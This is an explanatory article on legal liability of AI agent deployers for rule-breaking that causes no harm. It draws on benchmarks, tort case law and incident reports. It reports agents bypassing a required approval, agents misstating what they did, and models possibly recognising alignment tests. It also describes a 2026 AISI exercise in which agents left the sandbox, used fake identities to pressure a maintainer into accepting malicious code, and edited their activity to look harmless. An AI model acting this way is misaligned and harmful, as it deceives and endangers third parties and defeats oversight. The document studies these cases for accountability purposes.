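# Liability of AI agent deployers for unsafe decisions that caused no harm

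## What a harmless violation is and who answers for it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools, accounts or other systems. Companies use agents to write and run code, deal with customers and manage files. An agent can break a rule about how to do a task and still harm nobody, through luck or because someone caught the mistake in time. It is hard to say whether anyone should be legally liable for that, because much of liability law, especially negligence, depends on someone having suffered damage.

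The obvious candidate to answer for a harmless violation is the deployer, the person or organisation that puts an AI agent to work under its own authority. The developer is the organisation that built the model the agent runs on. A laboratory that tests its own agent is both developer and deployer, even if no customer ever uses the agent.

An agent commits a process violation when it breaks a rule about how a task must be done, whatever the result. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a real example. An agent had fixed a bug in a company's code, but releasing the fix required approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval requirement and released the fix. IMDA does not mention any damage from the release.

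*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models as patients' advocates dealing with insurers, clinics and suppliers in 47 simulated cases. Software checked each action as the agent took it. In 254 of the 921 runs that achieved every required outcome, and so would have passed a check of outcomes alone, the agent broke a procedural rule, most often by acting without a permission it needed.

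A harmless violation is a process violation that nobody has found to have caused harm. This classification depends on the current evidence, so it may change if someone later finds harm. A near miss is a harmless violation that could easily have caused serious harm.

Other sources define these terms differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts as an "incident" any event that caused or could have caused harm. It places near misses after hazards (flaws in a system) and situations (in which a flaw meets the outside world), and just before harm events. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for potential danger. The same skipped approval could therefore be an incident under the first definition and only a hazard under the second, which will matter to any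 deployer whose legal duties depend on one of those terms.

### An invented example

Suppose a company stores customer data, and its agent runs 10,000 deletion jobs a year. The agent must confirm that a backup exists before each deletion, but it skips this check in 1% of jobs, or 100 times a year. Each skip has, on average, a 0.2% chance of destroying data worth $1 million. These figures are invented.

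The expected loss per skip is 0.002 × $1,000,000 = $2,000. Over 100 skips that comes to $200,000 a year.

Yet each skip has a 0.998 probability of causing no loss. If the skips are independent, the probability that all 100 cause no loss is 0.998^100, or about 0.82. So in about 82% of years the company has 100 violations and no damage. Roughly 16% of years have one loss, and fewer than 2% have more than one.

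A year's losses therefore reveal very little about how careful the company is. A rival whose agent skipped the check half as often would have a clean year about 90% of the time, compared with 82% for the company. It would take many years to tell the two apart from their losses alone, but anyone with a year's logs could see 100 skips at the company and 50 at its rival. This comparison also assumes that losses are independent, which makes them more informative than they would otherwise be. If a faulty update can wipe out many backups at once, the expected loss stays at $200,000, but clean years become more common and bad years become worse.

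Only the numbers in this example are invented. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

### Four things "no harm" can mean

The phrase "no harm" has already caused trouble in medicine. In *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care*, Cooper, Williams and colleagues (2018) reviewed 21 schemes for grading the harm that errors do to patients. They found that the World Health Organization's scheme put every error without injury into a single category, so a reader could not tell an error that carried no risk from one that somebody had stopped in time. Two other schemes had four no-harm categories. Liability for AI agents also needs four, though not quite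 the same ones.

**The risk did not materialise.** For example, an agent deletes a customer's files without checking, but a backup happens to exist. Cooper and colleagues describe a patient on azathioprine, a drug that requires regular blood tests, who missed the tests for several months and came to no harm. The deployer was as careless as it would have been if the deletion had caused a $1 million loss. The case for a sanction to discourage carelessness is therefore about as strong as it would be after an accident, but there is nobody to compensate.

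**A safeguard or a third party stopped it.** In Cooper and colleagues' example, a receptionist issued a prescription for two tablets a day instead of one, and the chemist, who had served the patient before, noticed and corrected it. The storage company might hold every deletion for 24 hours, giving an engineer time to cancel the bad one. Someone outside the company may also stop the harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a volunteer maintainer of a software project who refused malicious code from an agent under test.

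It ought to matter whose safeguard prevented the harm. A deployer that built the 24-hour delay can fairly argue that its system as a whole worked, but one that was saved by an alert stranger cannot. The stranger may also have lost hours of work, in which case "no harm" is not quite accurate. Definitions of a near miss tend to blur this distinction. The hospital survey *Practice, perceived barriers and motivating factors to medical-incident reporting* defines one as a serious error that does no injury "because of chance or because it is intercepted". That may be good enough for learning from mistakes, but a court or regulator that treated luck and interception alike would ignore what may be the best fact in the deployer's favour.

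**The broken rule guarded against almost nothing.** The agent skips the backup check on a temporary file that the company can regenerate in a minute. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a study of software that checks agents' records for broken rules, reports a real example in which agents wrote text to the user and called a tool in the same message, although their instructions forbade it. One model did this in 128 of 140 runs, and the violation may not have changed the result of any of them. A penalty in such a case would punish disobedience that created almost no danger. An agent that ignores trivial rules may ignore important ones too, but that is a much stronger reason for an authority to inspect the deployer than to punish it.

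**Sometimes harm has occurred but nobody has found it yet.** An agent might delete an archive that had no backup, and the customer might not ask for it until a tax audit three years later. Cooper and colleagues have a category for reports that leave the outcome unclear, and illustrate it with a provider who collected samples from a patient and forgot to label the pots. In law, such a case is only provisionally harmless, because someone may still claim damages later if the time limit has not run out. Deployers may also be tempted not to look for damage, since any they find would spoil their record. An authority therefore has good reason to ask what the deployer did to look for damage before accepting that there was none.

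A log entry reading "check skipped, no loss reported" could describe any of the four cases. To tell them apart, someone has to find out whether a backup existed, who or what intervened, and what the file was for.

### The deployer's fault and the agent's act

*Agentic AI Part II*, a note by the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, points out that an AI agent cannot answer for a violation itself, since it cannot pay a fine or appear in court. A court can instead hold the deployer liable in two ways. It can find the deployer at fault for giving the agent overly wide permissions, failing to monitor it, or giving it unclear instructions. Or it can treat the agent's act as the deployer's own, much as it holds an employer liable for what an employee does at work. Lawyers call this vicarious liability.

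Lawyers disagree on whether the second way, vicarious liability, is open. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, start from American law and accept both ways. A principal can be at fault for choosing an agent carelessly ("negligent hiring") or failing to watch it ("negligent supervision"), and they think vicarious liability may also suit agents as they grow more autonomous. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, took the opposite view of English law in a non-binding statement. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the panel reasoned that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot commit a wrong of its own, so nobody can be vicariously liable for its acts as such.

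The choice changes the number of harmless violations. If the agent's act is the deployer's act, the storage company has committed 100 breaches a year, however careful it was. If only the company's own fault counts, the 100 skips are evidence of a breach, and the breach itself is a person's act or omission. For example, an engineer may have given the agent the power to delete without a lock that blocks deletion until the system finds a backup. That would be one breach that lasts until someone fixes it.

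IMDA's working group listed what a deployer typically controls: which data the agent can reach, whether it can read, write or delete, what extra guardrails apply, and when a human must approve. The typical deployer errors it listed are using the agent for the wrong job and failing to monitor or test it periodically. The group noted that when an agent follows its instructions, existing legal doctrines allow a court to "look through" the agent to the person who gave the instructions. It is harder to find human intention behind an act that departs from the instructions. Most process violations are such departures, so human intention tends to be harder to find behind harmless violations.

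Some members of the group answered that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so those who use them have accepted the risk. The UK panel took a similar view. It thought a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for harm from autonomous acts unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", in a passage quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. After 100 skipped checks last year, the storage company could hardly claim that the next one was unforeseeable.

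Still, a deployer is not always careless to allow a violation it could foresee. Herbosch (2025) observes in *Liability for AI Agents* that a deployer could avoid damage by verifying every output by hand, but would then lose most of the benefit of having an agent. Nobody would expect the storage company to recheck 10,000 jobs manually. It could be expected to use an automatic lock, however, because a lock is cheap and would catch nearly every skip.

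### Developer, deployer and user

Srinivasan (2026) describes the usual picture as a chain in which a developer builds the system, a deployer integrates it and a user directs it, with one or more of them liable for harm. In the storage company, the user is the employee who orders a deletion. The developer could be at fault if its model follows standing instructions unreliably and the developer did not disclose a lapse it knew of. The deployer answers for the missing lock and the unread logs, and the employee for a careless order or for approving a step without looking at it. IMDA's group thought responsibility should generally follow control, access to information and closeness to the end user. Developers have the most control over a model's basic behaviour but know the least about the job it will do, and the reverse is roughly true of deployers.

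In practice, the chain of responsibility includes more parties. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, the founder of PocketOS blamed the coding tool, the Anthropic model inside it, and the cloud provider Railway, whose interface erased the backups once the main database was gone. Srinivasan argues that systems in which several companies' agents work together are already too complex for the simple chain, and wants lawmakers to require records that let investigators trace who did what.

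In practice, deployers and developers settle much of this by contract. A deployer can negotiate a promise from the developer to cover certain losses, but that promise does not ordinarily bind injured third parties, and it gives the deployer no defence against a regulator or prosecutor.

### The forms liability can take

Four legal consequences are possible, and they differ in how much they depend on injury.

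- Damages are money that a court orders a defendant to pay to someone who has suffered a loss.
- An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, such as an order to suspend the agent's power to delete. A court can sometimes grant one against a threatened wrong, before any loss.
- Criminal punishment, for a company usually a fine, follows a prosecution. Some crimes consist in creating a danger, whether or not anyone comes to harm.
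- An administrative penalty is a sum that a public authority imposes for breach of a statutory duty, often without having to prove injury or intent. The EU's AI Act works this way when it lets regulators fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions, one of the examples in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

Damages are the standard harm-based sanction, a payment due only when harm occurs. An act-based sanction is due for the risky act itself, and it can be a criminal punishment or an administrative penalty. In the 82% of years without a loss, the storage company would owe its customers no compensation for lost data. A regulator with the power to fine the company could do so for any of the 100 skipped checks in any year, if it knew about them.

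The Singapore paper and the UK statement both deal with private law, where a claimant usually has no case without a loss. IMDA's group expressly set aside criminal law and regulation, the fields where conduct that harms no one can most easily count as a violation.

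## Recorded cases and measured rates of harmless violations

The fullest public record of a harmless violation comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Agents had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated computer network. In ten of those runs, an agent left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet.

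AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs.

Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, although it says some actions had a limited real-world effect.

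AISI was the deployer here, and a stranger's caution prevented harm. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, thanks to human vigilance. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes another case, in which a configuration error had made a task impossible and the agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. The agents behaved badly in both cases, but AISI can take credit for the outcome only in the second.

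### What AISI did before and after

AISI lists several of its own choices among the causes. It gave the agents open internet access because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. It also switched off the developers' safety filters to measure the models' full ability. Nobody was watching the runs live. General security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and AISI shut everything down within about an hour.

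The instructions were also at fault. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt implied that the agent could not solve the exercise without going beyond its intended scope. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people because it saw no need to give that instruction to models with alignment training. AISI adds that the faulty prompt cannot fully explain the behavior, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

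In AISI's account of the incident, the passage on internet access counts most against it on the question of its fault as a deployer. AISI had accepted the risk of allowing such access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". In its favour, AISI says such settings were common in tests of this kind, and it published the account a week after discovering the incident.

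AISI also told GitHub, which hosts the project, and helped it remove what the agents had left behind. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI has since tightened control of internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of the paused work.

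### Replaying the incident

During the incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that the people it was targeting were simulated. If that was an honest mistake, a deployer could prevent it from happening again by giving the agent better information. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took the agent's progress summary from just before it submitted the malicious code and added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, using a simulator to supply the responses so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would do harm.

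With about four added facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but even with 16 it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples.

That is a large effect for a short instruction, and AISI had given no such instruction in July. But a 12% failure rate is far too high if the instruction is the only safeguard. The exact figure may not carry over to ordinary use, where a deployer would normally put such a rule in the main prompt rather than in a summary of earlier work.

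The same researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether other models would do the same. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% of runs or fewer.

Even the low rates need careful interpretation. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but its written reasoning mostly gave practical obstacles as the reason for stopping, so it might do worse where the obstacles are smaller. Anthropic's newer models scored well, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had improved or had recognised the test. The high rate for GPT-6 Astra may instead overstate the risk, because in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated that the responses it was receiving were fabricated.

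### The same conduct with and without harm

Mythos 5 had already done something similar in one of Anthropic's tests, where nobody stopped it. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its models got into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to reach a security company's database. In another, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

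In both Mythos 5 cases, the model was working on an exercise that someone had set up badly, and it tried to spread malicious code through software that other people rely on. Whether this ended as a harmless violation or a break-in depended largely on whether a person examined the code before any system ran it.

Luck also played a part in a third incident. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped once it concluded that they were real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually kept attacking.

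Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. That is plausible for attacks this severe, but it applies less to everyday breaches such as a skipped approval.

Public examples from ordinary commercial use are less detailed. IMDA describes a coding agent that got around an approval, which is a useful example because the agent was doing normal work for a company. But IMDA does not say how many other releases the agent handled properly, so the case gives no violation rate. PocketOS became news because its database was deleted. If the backups had survived, the deletion might have been recorded only in a log. A company has little reason to publish a violation that hurt nobody, and its customers have no loss to ask about.

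### Violations hidden behind success

Researchers can fill this gap by giving agents tasks and checking every step. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) uses τ-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. The agent has a written policy on matters such as refunds and booking changes, and another model plays the customer. The benchmark scores success largely by the end result, such as whether the right booking is in the database.

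Cao and colleagues ran each task four times with each of three models. They then had GPT-5 read the transcripts as a judge and apply six checks:

- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
- whether it described the policy correctly
- whether it did what it claimed to have done
- whether it reported data accurately
- whether it respected the customer's stated wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

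Each of the six checks scores 1 or 0, as does the benchmark's own result. Multiplying all seven scores gives 1 only if the run succeeded without a violation. For instance, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of retail runs, but only 58% of runs were successes without a violation, so 27% of its successes included at least one.

| Model | Tasks | Runs that succeeded | Runs that succeeded without a violation | Share of successes with a violation |
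|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Between 27% and 78% of successes therefore involved a hidden violation. Checking the procedure also changed how the models ranked on retail tasks, where Mistral beat Kimi on results alone but fell behind it once violations counted. A deployer choosing between the two by success rate would have picked the one that broke more rules.

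The authors read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed violations in 124. This is good evidence that the flagged violations were real, but it doesn't show how many the judge missed, because the authors read only flagged runs.

It is much less clear that the violations mattered. The error counts for the three models add up to 178 errors in the 131 cases. Of these, 95 (53%) misstated the policy or data. One agent told a customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m., although it had booked the correct flight. Another 50 errors (28%) were actions or offers that breached policy, though these include needless transfers to human staff. Most of the rest were promised actions that the agent never carried out, and wishes or questions that it ignored.

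Some of these successes also caused harm. One agent charged a customer $209 after the customer had agreed to $69, and the benchmark still counted the task as a success. The method gives an invented flight number the same weight as an unauthorised payment, and Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future. Without that weighting, 27–78% can't be treated as the rate of near misses, which is presumably much lower.

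### Newer models and other tasks

All three models in that study date from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since, but later measurements still find hidden violations. *NOMOS* (October 2026) found a violation in 52 of 239 successful retail runs (22%), not far below the 28% in Vasudevan and colleagues' patient cases.

*NOMOS* mainly tested a remedy, software that turns a written policy into automatic checks that block forbidden actions before the agent can take them, much like the storage company's lock on deletions. With the checks on, the agent succeeded in 229 retail runs instead of 239, and only 11 of those 229 successes contained a violation. A deployer could have used the checks to remove about four fifths of the hidden violations while losing little completed work. The count of violations is somewhat disputable because a leading model reviewed 66 of the blocked actions and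 classified 36 as permissible.

In its hacking exercises, AISI found rule-breaking in some runs of all five models it examined, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic. It calls its figures lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the figure for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. AISI saw no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it broke the rules, so a deployer cannot assume that buying a better model will solve the problem. A deployer also cannot rely on asking the agent afterwards, because when AISI asked the models about their own violations, the models described them as wrong less than half the time.

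Unsafe runs sometimes fail the task too, however. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models in simulated aircraft emergencies. Of 296 unsafe runs, 276 also failed the task, so a check of results would have passed only 20. The safe steps in an emergency procedure usually help the task succeed, whereas an agent can skip an approval or identity check and still produce the right booking.

The measured rate also depends heavily on how the deployer, or the experimenter, sets up the work. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) used cases in which the agent could not see the facts that made an action forbidden. Human reviewers found violations in 286 of 300 risky runs, or 95%. Adding the organisation's general rules to the prompt, still without those facts, reduced the number to 122, or 41%. The benefit varied by model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 still breaking the rules in 15 of 60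 runs and GPT-5.4 nano in 51 of 60. Much of the fault in such a case would lie with whoever withheld the facts.

Small changes to what an agent is shown can matter as much as missing rules. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested small models that can run on a user's own device. When the agent was shown one earlier case with a correct outcome, violations by Nemotron-3.5-Lightning rose from 84 to 813 in 1,536 runs, while those by Qwen3.8-27B rose only from 0 to 17. A deployer might well include such an example hoping to make its agent more reliable.

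Two laboratories can get very different rates for the same model on similar tasks. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 attempted the final stage of the attack in 1% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. When Anthropic recreated its own Mythos 5 incident in simulation, the same two models took severely harmful actions roughly 30% of the time. Each rate is correct for the scenarios tested but is not a general violation rate for the model.

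### The missing rate of dangerous violations

None of this work measures how often agents commit dangerous violations in everyday use. The benchmarks use tasks that researchers wrote to be difficult or tempting, and AISI's incident happened with the usual filters off.

The largest search so far does not show how often agents commit harmless violations. After its incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million internal transcripts and found no further case as severe as the four it already knew of. Those four involved only seven runs, but this count does not give a rate for customers' work, because the scan covered tests, training and other internal records. Most of the transcripts also gave the agent little chance to attack an outsider, since the scan's first stage found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million. The scan was designed to find break-ins, so it would not have counted an agent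 that skipped a backup check inside its own company.

Benchmarks can estimate rates like how often the storage company's agent skips its backup check, though under artificial conditions. Testing the model alone cannot show how likely a skipped check is to destroy valuable data, because that depends on what the deployer has connected the agent to, what backups exist and who is watching. A deployer could estimate both the rate and the likelihood of harm from its own logs and systems, but only if it investigated harmless violations as well as accidents.

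## Why negligence law gives no claim without damage

A claimant who sues for negligence must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm, and a causal link between the breach and the harm (Adar and Perry, *Negligence Without Harm*, 2022). Under the harm requirement, the claim fails unless the claimant has suffered actual damage.

Suppose the storage company's agent deletes a customer's files without checking for a backup, and a backup happens to exist. The customer can probably prove duty, because the company took charge of the data, and breach, because the company still had no lock on deletions after last year's 100 skipped checks. Blaming the agent would not help the company much, at least in California. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), the state's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence.

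The claim fails because the customer still has every file and so has suffered no damage. Causation fails too, since there is no harm to trace back to the skipped backup check. Causation can be hard to prove even after a real loss, because courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable and, as Yao points out, neither the user nor the developer can predict the exact steps an agent will take. But this unpredictability would hardly help the storage company if files had been lost, since a backup check is there to prevent data loss.

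English courts have required harm since negligence became a separate tort (a civil wrong) in the nineteenth century. French and German law also make harm a key element of liability for fault. Adar and Perry quote an American appeals court's statement that "speeding is wrongful, but not tortious, if no one is injured".

### Asbestos, cigarettes and symptomless injuries

The rule holds even when the defendant admits negligence. Michael Buckley, a pipefitter, stripped asbestos insulation in the tunnels of Grand Central Terminal for about an hour each working day over three years. His employer, the railroad Metro-North, admitted negligence. His two experts put his added risk of death from cancer or another asbestos disease at 1–5% and 1–3%, but he had no symptoms. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court refused him damages for distress. It also refused him the $34,200 lump sum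 he sought for 36 years of medical check-ups.

The Court worried that judges and juries could not easily separate serious fears from trivial ones. It also worried about the number of possible claims, since tens of millions of Americans had been exposed to substances that might justify some medical monitoring, and paying healthy claimants might leave less money for people who fell ill later. The first worry is weaker for AI agents, because courts can use a log to check whose files an agent put at risk and when. But the number of claims is at least as great a concern, since one faulty agent could skip a check on every customer's files in an afternoon.

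Buckley sued under a federal statute for railway workers, but state courts have also relied on the decision. The US Department of Justice's brief to the Supreme Court in *Norfolk v. Ayers* lists courts in Georgia, Texas and Alabama that used it to reject claims for fear of disease or for medical monitoring.

In the Oregon Supreme Court's *Lowe v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2008), a smoker sued for herself and about 400,000 other Oregonians. She alleged no present illness, but asked for a court-supervised programme of lung scans and help quitting smoking. The court held that a raised risk of cancer is not damage. The cost of the scans was not damage either, because it was "purely economic loss", meaning a loss of money without injury to the claimant's person or property, and people do not ordinarily owe strangers a duty to prevent such loss. The court acknowledged good arguments on both sides.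 Courts in New Jersey, Utah and California had allowed claims for medical monitoring, while courts in Michigan and Kentucky had refused them.

In *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co* (2007), asbestos had left the claimants with pleural plaques, areas of thickened membrane around the lungs. The House of Lords rejected their claims despite this physical change, because plaques almost never cause symptoms and do not turn into other diseases. The UK Supreme Court's *Dryden and others v Johnson Matthey Plc* (2018) quotes Lord Hoffmann's definition of damage in *Rothwell* as "being worse off, physically or economically, so that compensation is an appropriate remedy".

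In *Dryden*, by contrast, the claimants succeeded. They were factory workers who had become sensitised to platinum salts through their employer's breach of duty. They had no symptoms and would probably never have any if they avoided the salts, but they could no longer do their old jobs. The court held that this loss of capacity was an injury. By analogy, a stray text file that an agent leaves on someone's server is something like a plaque, while a weakness that forces the owner to take the server offline is closer to the workers' sensitisation. The analogy is loose, since both cases concerned people's bodies, but it suggests that the owner should point to something the server can no longer do.

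Damage can also exist before anyone notices it. In *Cartledge v Jopling* (1963), which the *Dryden* judgment discusses, the House of Lords held that dust had injured steelworkers' lungs even though the men felt nothing. So if an agent destroys the only copy of an archive, the customer has probably suffered damage that day, even if nobody notices for years. The time limit for suing can also start then. The steelworkers' claims failed because it had already passed, although English statutes now allow extra time for hidden damage.

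### Concrete harm in US federal courts

A legislature could create a right to sue without damage, but the US Constitution limits who may use it in federal court. Federal courts hear only claimants with "standing". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Lessons for a Federal Private Right of Action in US Privacy Law* explains that standing requires a real and individual harm, even when a federal statute expressly allows people to sue.

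In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had put alerts on thousands of people's files saying they might be on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021) reports that the 1,853 people whose credit reports the bureau had sent to third parties had standing to sue over its careless procedures. The other 6,332 people, about 77% of the class, lacked standing because the false alert had stayed in the bureau's own files.

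Those 6,332 people were in much the same position as the storage company's customers in a year without losses. They argued that they had at least faced a risk. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) summarises the Court's answer that a suit for damages concerns past events, so a court can tell in hindsight whether the risk came about. Even if Congress let every customer claim $500 for each skipped backup check, a customer whose files survived probably could not claim it in federal court. State courts do not have to follow the federal rule, so a state legislature has more freedom to create such a claim.

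### Routes around the rule

Intact files are an easy case, because the customer has lost nothing. The case is harder if the storage company's agent, while looking for a missing file, finds a leaked password and uses it to log in to another company's server. It looks through some folders but changes nothing. The server's owner notices the strange login and pays a security firm $40,000 to investigate, and the firm finds no damage. This example is invented, but Anthropic's research model did something similar when it broke into other people's accounts.

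The owner is $40,000 poorer and did nothing wrong. Six routes might get the money back or at least get the owner into court.

**Distress.** Courts sometimes compensate fear, within narrow limits. Adar and Perry describe three approaches in American states. Some courts require a physical injury, more require that the claimant was in physical danger, and the most liberal require only that the distress was foreseeable. Most states also require the distress to be serious or to cause physical symptoms. A company cannot feel distress, and a private owner worried about the contents of some folders was in no physical danger. A distress claim might help a person whom an agent nearly injured, for example by steering a vehicle at them. In *Lowe*, the Oregon court left open whether a bystander could sue over a car that swerved off the road and just missed them.

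**The cost of monitoring or precautions.** This route looks closest to the owner's complaint. Justice Ginsburg, who dissented in part in *Buckley*, thought that having to pay for extra medical tests was itself an injury. She set out a test that a federal appeals court had used:

- the defendant's negligence significantly exposed the claimant to a proven hazardous substance
- the exposure significantly raised the risk of a serious latent disease
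- a reasonable doctor would therefore prescribe different monitoring
- tests exist that make early detection possible and useful

The owner can easily meet an equivalent of the last two conditions, since any competent security adviser would recommend an investigation after a strange login. But the first two concern toxic substances and disease, and a court would have to extend them considerably to cover a server. Adar and Perry knew of only two kinds of case in which courts regularly compensate people for money spent because of a risk that never materialised: medical monitoring and the repair of dangerous products or buildings. Some courts refuse compensation even in those cases.

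A concurring judge in *Lowe* repeated an example that suits the owner better. Smith rides a motorbike through a red light and knocks Jones down, and Jones lands on his head. The hospital runs expensive tests and finds nothing, but Jones can still recover their cost. The owner could argue that the login was like the knock and the investigation was like the tests. This is probably the owner's best argument in negligence, but a blow to the head is itself a physical harm, while the agent left the server unchanged. A court that followed the majority in *Lowe* would treat the $40,000 as pure economic loss and reject the claim.

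Many American courts allow claims for **loss of a chance** in medical cases. If a doctor's carelessness cuts a patient's chance of recovery from 40% to 25%, the patient or the family can recover 15% of the damages for the full injury. By the same arithmetic, each check the storage company skipped would be worth its expected loss of $2,000. But courts developed the doctrine for patients who did get worse or die, where nobody could prove that the doctor's carelessness was the cause. Once the backup turns up, the chance that the customer has lost the files is zero. The server's owner has not lost a chance of any kind. Adar and Perry report that courts have not accepted the broader theory that a raised risk is itself a harm.

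**Torts that need no damage.** Someone who walks across a field without permission commits trespass even if they leave no mark. For movable property such as computers, however, American courts usually require some harm to the thing or some loss of its use. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's trespass claim against a former employee who had sent mass emails to its staff, because the emails had neither damaged the computers nor impaired their working. Intel's lost staff time did not count as an injury to the computers. An agent that only looked through folders affected the server even less than the emails affected Intel's computers.

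The owner has a better chance under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows a civil claim over unauthorised access if the losses reach $5,000 in a year. The Act defines loss to include the cost of responding and assessing the damage, so the $40,000 should count. But the Act also requires intentional access. Nobody at the storage company meant to enter the server, so the owner would have to persuade a court to treat the agent's choice as the company's intention. This issue could decide the case, and it is a variant of the disagreement over vicarious liability.

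**Injunctions against threatened harm.** *TransUnion* is less strict about injunctions, because the Supreme Court accepted that an imminent and substantial risk of harm can support a request for one. But that only gives the owner standing to sue. Adar and Perry think that Buckley could not at any time have obtained an order to stop the exposure under existing negligence law. The owner would do better to rely on a threatened trespass or statutory breach, and would need evidence that the agent was likely to return. Deployers can usually remove that threat themselves, as AISI did by shutting down its tests. An injunction also would not repay the $40,000.

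A claim for breach of contract needs no damage, but a claimant who has lost nothing usually gets only a token sum. After *Rothwell*, the law scholar Robert Stevens wrote to a group of colleagues that the workers "would have had a perfectly good claim for breach of contract", and that their lawyers had never argued it. Oliphant (2007), in *Johnston v NEI*, replied by asking what losses they would have been compensated for. The lower courts in *Dryden* later gave a discouraging answer, holding that an employer's implied promise of a safe workplace protected workers from injury but not from financial loss alone. The Supreme Court did not need to decide the point.

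The terms of the contract therefore matter. If the storage company promised its customers a backup check before every deletion, each skipped check is a breach, and the contract could provide a refund for each one. If the server belongs to a stranger, there is no contract. But if it belongs to a supplier whose terms forbid such access and make the customer pay for any security investigation that follows, the owner can probably recover the $40,000. A contract term is the most reliable of the six routes, but only for people who already deal with the deployer.

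### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability removes the need to prove fault, but it keeps the need to prove damage. The EU's revised directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software and AI systems. The European Parliament lists the only three types of damage that count:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
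- damage to property or its destruction
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) also covers a case almost identical to that of the storage company's customer. Under its preamble, losing data does not automatically cause a material loss if the victim can retrieve it at no cost, for instance from a backup. A customer whose family photographs survive in a backup therefore has no claim under the directive if getting them back costs nothing. A business customer has no claim even if its work files are permanently lost.

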